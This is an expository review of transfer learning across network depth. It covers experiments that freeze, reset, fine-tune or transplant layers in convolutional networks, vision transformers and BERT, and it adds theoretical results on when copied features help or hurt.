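Matsoukas and colleagues compared the curves of convolutional networks and transformers on the five medical datasets from the previous section. At each cut point, they copied the ImageNet weights up to that block and drew the weights above it at random, with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights. They then fine-tuned the whole network and repeated each run five times. Even a network with no copied blocks has weights of the trained scale, so scale alone cannot explain a rise along the curve.

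For the convolutional networks, the curve was nearly flat on the large datasets and rose in a roughly straight line on the small ones. The performance of DeiT, the plain vision transformer, rose sharply over the first few blocks on every dataset. Swin, a transformer whose attention works within small regions of the image and at several scales, resembled DeiT on small datasets and on those close to ImageNet, but looked more like a convolutional network with enough data.

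The likely reason is that the early blocks of DeiT have to learn to attend locally, while convolutional networks are local by design. A convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels. In DeiT, any patch can attend to any other, so the network has to learn from examples that nearby patches usually matter most. With copied early blocks, DeiT had a mixture of local and global attention. When these blocks started from weight statistics alone, they did not learn to attend locally, even after fine-tuning. The tasks were the same for all the networks here, so the architecture must have shaped the curve, contrary to what Fayek and colleagues concluded from their speech networks.

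The first five of DeiT's 12 blocks performed about as well by themselves as the full network did. The later blocks may therefore not be needed for these tasks, whatever features they contain, so the early jump does not show that they are specific to ImageNet.

Matsoukas and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning to see where reuse ends and adaptation begins. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that reaches 1 when two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and scale. In DeiT, similarity was highest in the early and middle blocks, while the later blocks changed more from their ImageNet features. In ResNet-50, similarity stayed high in nearly all layers except the final ones. In both kinds of network, adaptation started closer to the input when there were more training images, so where it starts depends on the target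 dataset as well as the base network. *Transfusion* had shown that similarity is only indirect evidence of reuse.

Another result relevant to co-adaptation comes from Matsoukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned a partly copied transformer and then reset individual layers to their starting weights. The layers whose reset hurt performance most were often at the boundary between copied and new blocks. Evidently, much of the important learning went into connecting the two parts. However, the copied blocks could also change during fine-tuning, which makes the experiment closer to AnB+ than to AnB, and there was no same-task control. The result therefore shows that this connection has to be learned, but not that learning it is difficult.

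### Choosing which blocks to freeze

Today people often adapt a large transformer with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each trained weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a small r leaves few new parameters to learn. Lower blocks that get no correction stay frozen, and the first corrected block marks the cut point.

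*IRIS* (2026) varies this starting block in six vision transformers with different kinds of pre-training, using r = 8 and α = 16. Average performance across the new tasks was highest when adaptation began a quarter of the way up the network for DINOv3 and about a tenth of the way up for AIMv2-L. In both models, the best starting point coincided with the depth at which the unadapted network scored highest on a measure of selectivity for edge orientation. This fits the idea that the lowest layers form a general low-level stage, though its length evidently differs between networks.

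The upper blocks in *IRIS* keep their pre-trained weights, so no new layers have to be fitted to the frozen ones. As in the 2014 experiment, freezing more layers leaves fewer that can adapt. When training starts above the best starting point, the fall in performance could come from having fewer trainable layers as much as from the specificity of the frozen features. The result of starting lower is easier to interpret, because the network does slightly worse even though more layers can adapt.

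Researchers who need a working system may choose which layers to freeze without comparing every option. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) presents a vision transformer for finding gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The researchers trained the network on simulations, then fine-tuned blocks 9 to 12 on real images from the Euclid space telescope, keeping blocks 1 to 8 frozen. They based this split on two measurements. A classifier applied to the output of one block at a time stayed below 80% accuracy up to block 8, then reached 92% at block 9. CKA showed that fine-tuning changed blocks 10 to 12 most and left blocks 3 to 9 fairly stable.

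But blocks 1 and 2 had also changed substantially. The researchers froze them anyway, partly because their features had given the classifier little information for telling lenses from other objects. This is a weak reason, because a low block can be essential to all the layers above it, and may need to adapt to real photographs, even if the final classes are hard to predict directly from its output. Freezing these two blocks may well be a good choice, but these measurements don't establish that.

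### Resetting the upper blocks of BERT

Language models show the same gap between what a block makes readable and what it contributes. BERT is a transformer trained on raw text to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Tamkin, Singh and colleagues kept the first k blocks of the 12-block version, gave the rest new random weights and fine-tuned everything on a new task. They never reset the word embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the input words.

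The three tasks were to tell whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a paragraph answers a question (QNLI) and whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA). Tamkin and colleagues used 500, 5,000 or 50,000 training examples, though CoLA was too small for the 50,000-example size. With 500 examples they ran 50 trials per setting, because the results depend heavily on which examples are sampled.

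A linear classifier on any of the first six blocks scored close to chance on all three tasks. Yet keeping those six blocks and resetting the other six worked much better than resetting all 12. The early blocks evidently compute something that the later ones depend on, even if it doesn't yet separate positive reviews from negative ones.

The early blocks contributed more when there was more data, except on SST-2 with 500 examples. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network with many examples can learn its own replacement for the middle and upper blocks, while one with few has to rely on the pre-trained ones. A flat stretch in the upper half of such a curve may therefore mean that the pre-trained blocks there don't suit the new task, or that they suit it well but are easy to replace.

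Moving the cut upwards also changes both how many blocks are pre-trained and which ones. To separate these effects, Tamkin and colleagues took each run of three neighbouring blocks and either reset only those three or kept only those three pre-trained. With 5,000 examples, early blocks were generally the most useful, but the pattern depended on the task. On QNLI, nearly all the benefit came from the first four blocks. Performance on SST-2 fell most when middle blocks were reset, and on CoLA the effects were spread more evenly.

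Resetting a single block made almost no difference, except for the first block on CoLA. The residual connections may help here. Each of the two steps in a BERT block computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}\big(x + f(x)\big)$$

where x is the input, f is attention or the small fully connected network, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The new random weights are small (their standard deviation is 0.02), so f(x) starts out as a modest addition, and most of x passes through. The blocks above still receive something like what they are used to. AlexNet has no such path, and a new random layer there replaces its input altogether. Tamkin and colleagues make a related point, that fine-tuning can teach BERT to ignore a reset block if it doesn't help.

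The blocks still depend heavily on one another. When Tamkin and colleagues kept all 12 of BERT's pre-trained blocks but shuffled their order, average performance after fine-tuning was not much better than with random weights. Shuffling preserves the scale of each block's weights and the features it can compute, so these alone can't explain BERT's success on new tasks. Each block must also be able to use the output of the one before it. Orders that did well on one of the three tasks tended to do well on the others (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83), though this result is based on only ten shuffles.

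This dependence isn't necessarily fragile in the sense Yosinski and colleagues used in 2014. Tamkin and colleagues froze no layers in their experiments, and fine-tuning easily rebuilt a single missing block.

### When a reset helps

Resetting BERT's top blocks before fine-tuning might even help if those blocks are specific to guessing hidden words. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) cite the 2014 paper as a reason to try this in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. They used the 24-block version of BERT, reset between one and six of the top blocks along with a small layer that summarises the text for classification, and then fine-tuned the whole model. They chose how many blocks to reset for each dataset by validation score.

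The table gives average test scores over 20 runs, first for the customary three epochs and then for longer fine-tuning. "1k" refers to a sample of 1,000 training examples:

| Dataset | 3 epochs, standard | 3 epochs, top reset | Longer, standard | Longer, top reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| MRPC | 90.8 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| STS-B | 89.0 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
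| CoLA | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| MRPC (1k) | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| QNLI (1k) | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| MNLI (1k) | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |

After three epochs on 1,000 examples, which is only 96 training steps, the reset networks did better than standard fine-tuning on every dataset. With more steps, standard fine-tuning mostly caught up. The reset networks' gain on MNLI shrank from 14.2 points to 1.3, and their gain on CoLA became a small loss. So the pre-trained top blocks mainly slow down learning and seldom prevent the network from eventually reaching a good result.

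Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top blocks may be overspecialised to BERT's original task. They point out that the reset top blocks moved less from their starting weights during fine-tuning than the pre-trained ones did, perhaps because they needed less adjustment. Resetting more blocks improved results at first, but the gains then levelled off or reversed, and the best number of blocks to reset differed between datasets. Resetting ten blocks forced the bottom blocks to change more, which suggests that it had removed useful general features.

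Specificity is a plausible explanation, but the reset changed the scale of the weights as well as their features. Small initial weights might speed up fine-tuning for reasons similar to those that made scale matter in *Transfusion*. Giving the top blocks random weights at the trained scale, as Matsoukas and colleagues did, would have tested this.

Neither BERT experiment includes a same-task control, which would require resetting the upper blocks and retraining them to fill in hidden words. That takes much more compute than fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences. Both experiments also let the lower blocks learn. This was enough to remove the performance drop in AlexNet, so it is unsurprising that BERT did not show one either.

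### Moving blocks between trained transformers

Some recent studies copy blocks from one trained transformer into another and test the result immediately, without training any new layers. Further training therefore can't affect the result, either by failing to find a fit between the copied blocks and the rest of the network or by creating one.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) gives the clearest example of a mismatch. The paper reports that encoders, BERT-like models that normally learn by filling in hidden words, improved when they spent part of their further training predicting each next word from the previous ones, before returning to hidden words. In a French model, freezing the lowest blocks (0 to 7) during this detour reduced the final score from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing blocks 8 to 14 reduced it only to 61.2%. Most of the benefit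 therefore depended on changes in the low blocks.

They then copied those low blocks into a model that had skipped the detour, and its features became worse than those of either original model. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch with the middle and upper blocks, which had co-adapted with different low blocks. Copying the top blocks also did harm. So blocks that are valuable in the network that trained them can harm a closely related one. These results don't show whether the upper blocks could have learned to use the new low ones with some training.

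A mismatch can arise even at the input. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) studies small 12-block language models, some trained on program code and one on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The score is a correlation that measures how well a model's activations predict human brain responses to sentences. The story model scored 0.114. When the researchers put all 12 of its blocks into the code models but kept the code models' embeddings, the correlation stayed near 0.07 for three of them and fell to −0.01 for the fourth.

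Copying the story model's first four blocks along with its embeddings brought every code model up to 0.114. This was measured at block 9, after the signal had passed through several blocks trained only on code. In this respect the middle blocks could be swapped between models, but the copied blocks needed their original embeddings. The researchers note that a small trained layer between embeddings and blocks might fix the mismatch. Comparing models with brain responses also measures something different from task accuracy, and the experiment used only one story model and one model for each kind of code.

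Some transplants do work. *Beyond Learning* (2026) moves a few modules, chosen by their activations, between language models and reports that this partly recovers mathematical reasoning abilities without any training. Success seems to depend on how similar the two models are and which modules are moved, but none of these studies varies both systematically.

### Comparing the curves

The networks differ in so many respects that their curves need the set-up beside them. "Scaled random" weights have the mean and variance of trained ones:

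| Network | Layers below the cut | Layers above the cut start from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2014) | frozen | random weights | loss grows with depth; control loses most at layers 4 and 5 |
| DenseNet-40 | frozen | copied weights | loss depends on the direction of transfer |
| Speech networks, phonemes and emotion | frozen | copied weights | loss grows gradually |
| DeepSpeech, English to German | frozen | copied weights | almost no change after layer 2 |
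| ResNet-50, medical images | fine-tuned | scaled random weights | flat, or a steady rise with more copied layers |
| DeiT, medical images | fine-tuned | scaled random weights | steep rise over the early blocks |
| DINOv3 | frozen | copied weights, with LoRA | best cut a quarter of the way up |
| BERT, 12 blocks | fine-tuned | random weights | early blocks usually help most |
| BERT, 24 blocks | fine-tuned | random weights (top 1 to 6 only) | a reset speeds up learning |

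Most of these results are compatible with features that become more specific with depth, and none shows features becoming more general. But the lowest layers can be useful for many tasks and still need some adjustment to each. The French encoder improved only if its low blocks could change, and the first two blocks of the lens-finding network changed a good deal when it moved from simulations to real images.

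The shift is gradual in some networks and abrupt in others, and the abrupt shifts often occur where the architecture changes. In the speech networks transferred between languages, the more specific region began with the fully connected layers. In AlexNet, the change of task became the main cause of lost accuracy at layers 6 and above, which are also the fully connected layers. Because layer type changes with depth in both cases, part of the apparent effect of depth may come from layer type. Transformers would be better for separating the two effects because their blocks all have the same design, though DeiT's steep rise shows that these blocks can still contribute very unequally.

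These curves should not be expected to show the loss in the middle of the network, because that loss requires both frozen lower layers and new upper ones. The later image and text experiments in the table either fine-tuned the lower layers or copied the upper ones, and AlexNet is the only network there with a same-task control. The missing experiment would freeze the first n blocks of BERT, reset the others, retrain them to predict hidden words, and compare the result with the original model. Residual connections might make the loss smaller than in AlexNet, since new blocks begin by passing on most of what they receive. However, the failed transplant in the French encoder suggests that the blocks depend on each other, so the new ones could still have something to relearn.

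## How task similarity and the amount of data change the best cut point

The 2014 ImageNet splits tested only two degrees of task similarity, one by dividing the classes randomly in half and the other by separating man-made from natural things. Every target task had more than half a million images, and with so much data, freezing copied layers gave no advantage over training from scratch. When target images are scarce, frozen layers can raise accuracy, and the best cut point (the n with the highest accuracy on the target task) may lie anywhere in the network. Later researchers varied task similarity or the amount of target data in known steps to see how the best cut point changes.

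### Defrosting profiles

In *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023) repeated the AnB procedure (frozen layers from a source task, new layers above them) on residual networks, with as few as four target images per class. They first froze every layer except the output layer, then froze progressively fewer until the whole network was new. They call the plot of test accuracy against the number of frozen layers a defrosting profile.

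The best cut point depends on two opposing effects. As a network learns the source task, its layers discard information irrelevant to that task, and later layers can't restore it. If the target task depends on that information, freezing fewer layers is better. But when there are few target images, training more layers on them increases the risk of overfitting, which favours freezing more.

One of their target tasks was to tell whether a small patch of breast tissue contains invasive ductal carcinoma, a common cancer. They started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and used 500, 5,000, 10,000 or 50,000 patches per class. The best cut point moved towards the input as the number of patches grew. With 5,000 patches per class and the best cut point, the network did about as well as one with ten times more patches and only its output layer retrained. (The paper's introduction puts the saving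 at more than five times.)

That is a large reduction in the labelled data needed, but it may be smaller for new patients. The 277,524 patches come from only 162 scans. Gerace and colleagues describe dividing the patches into training and test sets, but don't mention keeping each scan's patches in the same set. If some scans had patches in both sets, the retrained layers could have gained accuracy by learning what those scans look like.

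### Copies of CIFAR-10

ImageNet and breast tissue differ in too many ways to show how similarity affects the best cut point. Gerace and colleagues therefore made artificial copies of CIFAR-10 and used them as source tasks, with the real CIFAR-10 as the target. The copies keep the ten classes, so only the images change:

- IsoGM draws images from a mixture of Gaussian distributions that matches CIFAR-10's average pixel values but ignores how pixels vary together.
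- GM also matches the covariances, which describe how pixel values vary together. Its images still contain no recognisable objects.
- L4, L32 and L256 are reconstructions by autoencoders, networks that squeeze each image into a short list of numbers (here 4, 32 or 256) and rebuild it from them. Longer lists give more faithful images.

The network was a Wide ResNet with 28 layers. These are the best cut points for three of the copies:

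| Source task | Best choice with 384 CIFAR-10 images per class | With all 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|
| IsoGM | retrain everything | retrain everything |
| GM | freeze part of the network | early layers can stay frozen at no cost |
| L256 | freeze nearly everything | retrain everything |

For a fixed amount of target data, the best cut point moves towards the output as the source images become more like the target images. IsoGM is so different from the target images that copying layers trained on it hurt performance even when those images were extremely scarce.

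In the L256 case, the autoencoder rebuilds CIFAR-10's own images, so the source network has already trained on close copies of the whole training set, with the right labels. Retraining its upper layers on 384 images per class replaces what they learned from 5,000 per class, so the resulting harm is unsurprising. L256 is an extreme case of similarity, and few practical source tasks come that close.

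As Gerace and colleagues increased the target data for GM from 16 to 5,000 images per class, the best cut point again moved towards the input. The copied features came from the same source task throughout, so the extra target data can't have made them more specific. The best cut point is therefore a poor marker of where features become specific. It is where the harm from unsuitable frozen features starts to outweigh the harm from overfitting, which depends on the number of target images.

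The best cut point doesn't always depend on the data. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) studies networks that each learn a single image by mapping pixel positions to colours. Their lower layers come from earlier training on a group of images. The best freezing depth was the same for every source and target dataset tested, and depended only on the architecture. In the paper's layer numbering, it was 1 for a design called SIREN and 0 for one called FFMLP. This result may not apply to classifiers, because fitting one image is a narrow task and each fit lasted only 500 steps. On the high-resolution Kodak photographs, freezing helped partly because a fully trainable network could not converge in that time.

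### A close copy in place of the same-task control

Gerace and colleagues ran no same-task control, but their experiments with the most faithful reconstructions of CIFAR-10 are nearly one. They trained a network on the reconstructions and then retrained its upper layers on CIFAR-10 itself, which is much like BnB. If co-adaptation affected this Wide ResNet as it seemed to affect AlexNet, the profile with all the target images should dip at the middle cut points and recover near the output.

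Gerace and colleagues do not mention such a dip, and they describe their profiles as generally regular enough to predict from a few points. This suggests that fragile co-adaptation is weak in this residual network, but the experiment was not designed to test that. The reconstructions lose some detail, so part of any drop in performance would come from the change of images. The researchers were also looking for the highest point of each curve, so they might not have mentioned a dip of a point or two. The Wide ResNet differs from AlexNet in its residual connections, batch normalisation and width, any of which might make frozen layers easier to build on.

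### A family of equations

In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Martin Magill, Faisal Qureshi and Hendrick de Haan varied the task by changing a single number. Their networks solve Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 u(x, y) = s(x, y),$$

on a square with u = 0 along the edges. Physically, u is the electric potential around a small blob of charge in a box with grounded walls, and s describes the charge. The blob sits at the point (x′, 0), so moving it sideways by Δx′ gives a new task at a known distance from the old one. Each network has four hidden layers of equal width, takes a position (x, y) as input and outputs the potential there.

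Retraining networks for every pair of positions would have taken too long, so Magill and colleagues compared layers directly, using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). To compare two layers, they fed the same inputs to both networks and recorded the activations. They then found a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums were as correlated as possible, and repeated the search for further pairs of sums that were uncorrelated with the earlier ones. They added up the correlations to get a score ρ. Most of the correlations were close to either 1 or 0, so ρ is roughly the number of dimensions that the two layers share.

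Two networks can differ even when they learn the same task, because they start from different random weights. The definition of specificity allows for this:

$$\text{specificity} = \text{average over } \Delta x' \text{ of } \frac{\big|\langle \rho_0 \rangle - \langle \rho_{\Delta x'} \rangle\big|}{\langle \rho_0 \rangle}$$

Here ⟨ρ₀⟩ is the average score for two networks trained on the same equation from different random starts, and ⟨ρ_Δx′⟩ is the average for two networks whose charges are Δx′ apart. A perfectly general layer has a specificity of zero. If layers trained on the same equation share 10 dimensions and layers trained on different equations share 9.5, the specificity is 5%.

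The first layer was the most general at nearly every width, and the deeper layers were progressively more specific. Width mattered most for the third layer, which was highly specific in narrow networks and fairly general in moderately wide ones. In very wide networks the second and third layers became more specific again, though the researchers suspect that training had stopped too early in those networks. So where features become specific can depend on the network's width as well as the pair of tasks.

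Magill and colleagues checked the method against the 2014 procedure. They copied layers from networks trained with the charge at x′ = 0 into networks for x′ = 0.6, at widths of 8, 16, 20 and 24, with all the 2014 controls. They then divided the loss of the frozen transfer network by the loss of the frozen control. The ratio was about 5 for the first two layers, which they count as general within the error of the measurement, and about 100,000 for the fourth. For the third layer, the ratio fell from 64 at width 8 to 18 at width 16, while the SVCCA specificity fell from about 5% to 2%. The two methods therefore agree on which layers are specific and on how width affects the third.

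The ratio is a rough measure because the control network solved the equation for x′ = 0, while the transfer network solved it for x′ = 0.6. (In the 2014 experiments, both networks were tested on task B.) Any difference in difficulty between the two equations affects the ratio, though hardly by a factor of 100,000. The main advantage of SVCCA is speed. Once the original networks were trained, computing all the specificities took about 15 minutes, while the transfer experiments took hundreds of hours and covered only one pair of charge positions.

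The controls also bear on two unsettled points from 2014. First, the frozen control at width 8 showed possible co-adaptation, mainly with three copied layers. These networks train on random points from the square, redrawn every 100 epochs, so they have practically unlimited data and little chance to overfit. If the drop in performance is real, it is a failure of optimisation, as Yosinski and colleagues had assumed for AlexNet. Second, fine-tuning layers from the other equation brought no gain over fine-tuning layers from the same one. That fits the suspicion that the 2014 gain came from the extra images, since a second equation supplies no data that the network lacks.

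### Different features can serve equally well

Magill and colleagues use similarity as a measure of generality. They assume that if some features work well for several tasks, networks trained on any of those tasks will learn similar ones, which need not be true. Their own networks of width 20 differed in about 15% of the components of layers 3 and 4 when only the random initialization changed. Different features can evidently solve the same equation, so a layer may look specific to its task but still transfer well.

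Gerace and colleagues trained one Wide ResNet on GM and another on the full CIFAR-10 from random weights. The first-layer weights ended up far apart, with a cosine distance of about 0.6 (0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated). The researchers then trained the CIFAR-10 network again with a penalty that pulled the weights of its first ten layers towards those of the GM network. Even a very strong penalty barely changed its accuracy. The GM weights were nearly as good for CIFAR-10 as the weights learned without the penalty, but comparing the weights would not have revealed this.

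Comparing activations worked better. For each CIFAR-10 test image i, Gerace and colleagues found its nearest neighbour according to one network's activations, then counted how many images were closer to i according to the other network's activations. Calling this count nᵢ, they defined the information imbalance of a layer as

$$\frac{2}{N^2} \sum_i n_i$$

where N is the number of test images. It is near 0 if the first network's neighbours are also neighbours in the second, and 1 if the first network gives no information about the second. Networks trained on GM and on CIFAR-10 had almost equivalent activations up to about layer 10 by this measure, and those trained on L256 and CIFAR-10 stayed close until the last few layers. The profiles with all the target images agreed with this ordering. Still, Gerace and colleagues could not turn it into a rule for choosing the cut point, and had to compare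 the options on held-out target images.

Similarity scores are also hard to convert into accuracy. In the equation networks of width 8, the third layer had a specificity of only 5%, but the loss was 64 times that of the control. A layer can be similar overall and still transfer badly if the few dimensions that differ are the ones the new task needs.

### When the lower layers need to change

All these experiments freeze layers from the input upwards, on the assumption that the lowest layers are safest to keep. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, dropped that restriction. They took a trained network, fine-tuned one block of layers and froze the rest. No layer started from random weights, so the tuned block had to work with the frozen layers above and below it.

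Their target data differed from the source data in three ways. In some datasets the images were corrupted, for example by noise or blur. In others the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes, such as different vegetables in the class "vegetables". In the third group the relation between features and labels changed. CIFAR-Flip reverses the numbering of the ten classes, while in Waterbirds and CelebA the source data contain a misleading correlation, such as one between hair colour and gender, that the target data lack. The table gives accuracy on the target data for residual networks:

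| Dataset | Change | Best part to tune | Only that part | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | corrupted images | first block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet-C | corrupted images | first block | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Living-17 | new subtypes | a middle block | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Entity-30 | new subtypes | a middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-Flip | labels | last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Waterbirds | labels | last layer | 89.9% | 88.0% |
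| CelebA | labels | last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Some of these gains are too small to mean much, such as the 0.4 points on Living-17. The pattern in the third column is more convincing, and two tests on a vision transformer support it. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from hospitals with different lighting. Tuning only the embedding layer at the input gave 95.6% on this dataset, compared with 92.3% for tuning all layers and 87.5% for tuning the last three. FMoW contains satellite images in which building shapes vary by region. Tuning the last three layers worked best there, with 44.9% compared with 38.9% for all layers.

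Lee and colleagues also added noise to the weights of one block of a network, then tried to repair the damage by tuning one block at a time. With noise in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning all layers and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer. Tuning the third block compensated for noise in the last layer (92.0%), but tuning the last layer did not compensate for noise in the third block (62.0%). This fits the argument that later layers can't recover what earlier ones have lost.

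A two-layer network shows why the place of the change matters. Let the network compute

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$$

where B holds the first-layer weights, v the last-layer weights, and φ sets negative values to zero. Suppose every target image is a distorted version Ax of a source image x, with the same label, and that the distortion A can be reversed. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels it exactly, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v may not be enough, because the old first layer can miss directions that matter in the distorted images. If the images stay the same but every label is multiplied by t, then multiplying v by t solves the problem. The first layer may be unable to do so. For instance, if all the weights in v are positive, the output can never be negative, whatever B is.

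Lee and colleagues also proved that when the data changes in certain ways and there are few target examples, tuning only the first layer of a two-layer linear network reaches zero loss, while tuning both layers never does. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer to fit the few new examples, which makes it worse on inputs they don't cover. The advantage of tuning only the first layer depends on having little data. On CIFAR-C, the gap between tuning the first block and tuning everything shrank as the number of images grew.

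These results limit the rule that early layers are general and should stay frozen. A first layer can be general across kinds of objects and still be specific to sharp, well-lit photographs. The random ImageNet splits could not have shown this, since both halves contained the same sort of photograph. Defrosting profiles do not show it either, because every network in them that retrains the first layer also discards all the layers above. Tuning only the first block is practical only if the classes stay the same, since a new list of classes needs a new output layer.

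### When copying does harm, in theory

Simplified networks make it possible to calculate when transfer fails. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, solved the case of a very wide two-layer linear network that learns a source task, has its features frozen and then learns a target task from them. Each task is to predict a weighted sum of D random inputs. The similarity α is 1 if the two tasks weight the inputs in the same way and 0 if their weightings are unrelated. Let ν₂ be the number of target examples divided by D, and χ the strength with which source training has amplified the source task's direction. With unlimited source data, the loss on new target examples is, after some rearrangement,

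$$(1 - \nu_2)\left[1 - \alpha^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{(1 + \chi \nu_2)^2}\right)\right]$$

for ν₂ up to 1. Training without the source task gives 1 − ν₂, so copying never does harm here, and any similarity at all makes it useful. Take ν₂ = 0.5 and χ = 2. The loss is 0.5 without copying, 0.41 with α = 0.5 and 0.125 with α = 1.

Limited source data change this, because the features then also contain noise from the particular source examples. In the extreme case, source training is so strong that the features collapse to a single direction. If the noise in that direction is unrelated to the target task, the loss is

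$$1 - \nu_1 \alpha^2$$

where ν₁ (at most 1) is the number of source examples divided by D. More target data can't lower this loss, because the frozen features have only one direction to offer. Comparing it with 1 − ν₂ shows that copying does harm once

$$\nu_2 > \nu_1 \alpha^2$$

For instance, with 1,000 inputs, 800 source examples and a similarity of 0.9, frozen features help when there are up to 648 target examples and hurt when there are more. As in the defrosting profiles, frozen features are more useful when the tasks are similar and less useful when target data are plentiful.

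Networks with nonlinear units behave in much the same way. In *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2021) calculated the error of a two-layer network whose first layer was copied and frozen. Their method, from statistical physics, is not fully rigorous, but its results matched their simulations. Copied features beat training from scratch when target examples were few or the tasks were closely related. When the tasks were unrelated enough, copied features could do worse than random ones. In the 2014 experiment, even features learned on man-made things did much better than random features on natural things, so those two tasks were still far from that unrelated.

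The 2021 model also helps explain an asymmetry that Fayek and colleagues found between CIFAR and house numbers, which could have come from the amount of data instead. Gerace and colleagues copied features in both directions between a task with all the handwritten letters and one with only some of them, using source sets of equal size. With few target examples, copying from the richer task to the simpler one gained about 10 points, and copying the other way gained about 5. A network therefore seems to learn fewer reusable features from a narrow source task, even when that task has as many images as a broader one.

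A penalty on moving away from the copied weights is a middle course between freezing them and training from scratch. In *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect of this penalty in a network with one hidden layer. When the target data kept 90% of the source features, the strongest penalty, which amounts to freezing, was best. When the target data kept half of the features, freezing was no better than training from scratch, and a moderate penalty helped slightly.

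Copied weights can also do harm when they are fine-tuned. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network that copies some of its filters, starts the others from random weights and trains them all. In this network, copying does harm when the two tasks share only a very weak signal, even if the source network trained on plenty of clean data. Training on the source task makes the copied weights large, and on the target task they amplify noise instead of the shared signal. The scale of copied weights, which sped up training on medical images, can therefore also lower accuracy.

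How similar two tasks must be for copying to help depends on the model. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) finds that copying switches sharply from harmful to helpful as similarity rises in single-layer networks. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2021) puts the switch at a similarity of one half when source examples far outnumber target examples. The second paper covers networks whose hidden features barely change in training, so copying mostly carries over the old solution, which can be wrong for the new task. That could explain why its result differs from that of Lauditi and colleagues, who found no harm with unlimited source data. *Features are fate* (2024) proves for deep linear networks that distances between the source and target data are not enough to predict whether copying will help, and proposes measuring task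 similarity in terms of the learned features.

None of these results predicts the best cut point. Most of them concern networks with a single hidden layer, where the only choices are whether to copy that layer and how strongly to limit changes to its weights. Lauditi and colleagues identify how many layers to keep as a problem for future work.

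## Resetting and removing layers in trained networks

A quicker way to study how layers depend on each other is to reset or remove one layer of a trained network and measure accuracy without retraining. Each test requires only a pass through the test data.

Resetting or removing a layer tests whether the existing upper layers depend on what that layer used to compute. If they do, accuracy falls. The same-task control instead tests whether new upper layers can learn to use the layers below as well as the old ones did. A network can do badly on the first test and well on the second. For example, giving AlexNet's softmax layer random weights would reduce its accuracy to chance, yet B7B, which trains a new softmax layer from random weights, loses almost no accuracy. A network might also stay accurate after losing any single layer but fail to relearn four upper layers at once.

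### Two kinds of reset

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* compares two ways of undoing a layer's training. Re-initialisation returns the layer to the random weights it had before training, while re-randomisation gives it new random weights from the same distribution. In both tests, the other layers keep their trained weights. The researchers call a layer "critical" if resetting it seriously harms performance and "ambient" ("robust" in the 2022 journal version) if the harm is negligible. They set no threshold between the two because the contrast was sharp enough not to need one. Module criticality, which Neyshabur and colleagues measured in fine-tuned networks, is a more gradual version of this test.

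Both resets replace trained weights with random ones of the same scale, but they did unequal harm to a network trained to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 256 units each. Re-randomising any layer brought the network's accuracy down to chance. Re-initialising the first layer also did great harm, but each layer above it worked about as well with its starting weights as with its trained ones.

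Training had evidently mattered little for those upper layers, but the network still depended on their particular random weights, probably because the other layers had adapted to them. If so, this is a strong form of dependence between layers that re-initialisation alone would not have revealed.

A layer might also tolerate re-initialisation because training had barely moved its weights. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the weights of the more tolerant upper layers had moved less overall, but in the MNIST network, the distance a layer's weights had moved had no obvious relation to its tolerance.

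Widening the layers of fully connected networks made their upper layers more tolerant of re-initialisation, though the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on the easier MNIST. The plain convolutional VGG networks had more critical layers than the small MNIST network, but these were again near the input, and the top layers tolerated re-initialisation.

### Resets in residual networks

A residual network for images usually has about four stages, each with several blocks. The height and width of the activations halve from one stage to the next, and the number of filters doubles. The input and output of a stage's first block therefore have different shapes, so the block's skip connection has to convert the input before adding it to the output. The other blocks have identity skip connections, which pass the input on unchanged.

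In these networks the critical layers were spread out, with each stage behaving much like a small plain network. Unlike fully connected layers, residual blocks that tolerated being reset to their starting weights also tolerated new random ones. The researchers suggest that the identity skip connection carries most of the signal, so what the rest of the block computes matters less. The final linear layer, which has no skip connection, tolerated a reset to its starting weights but not to new random ones.

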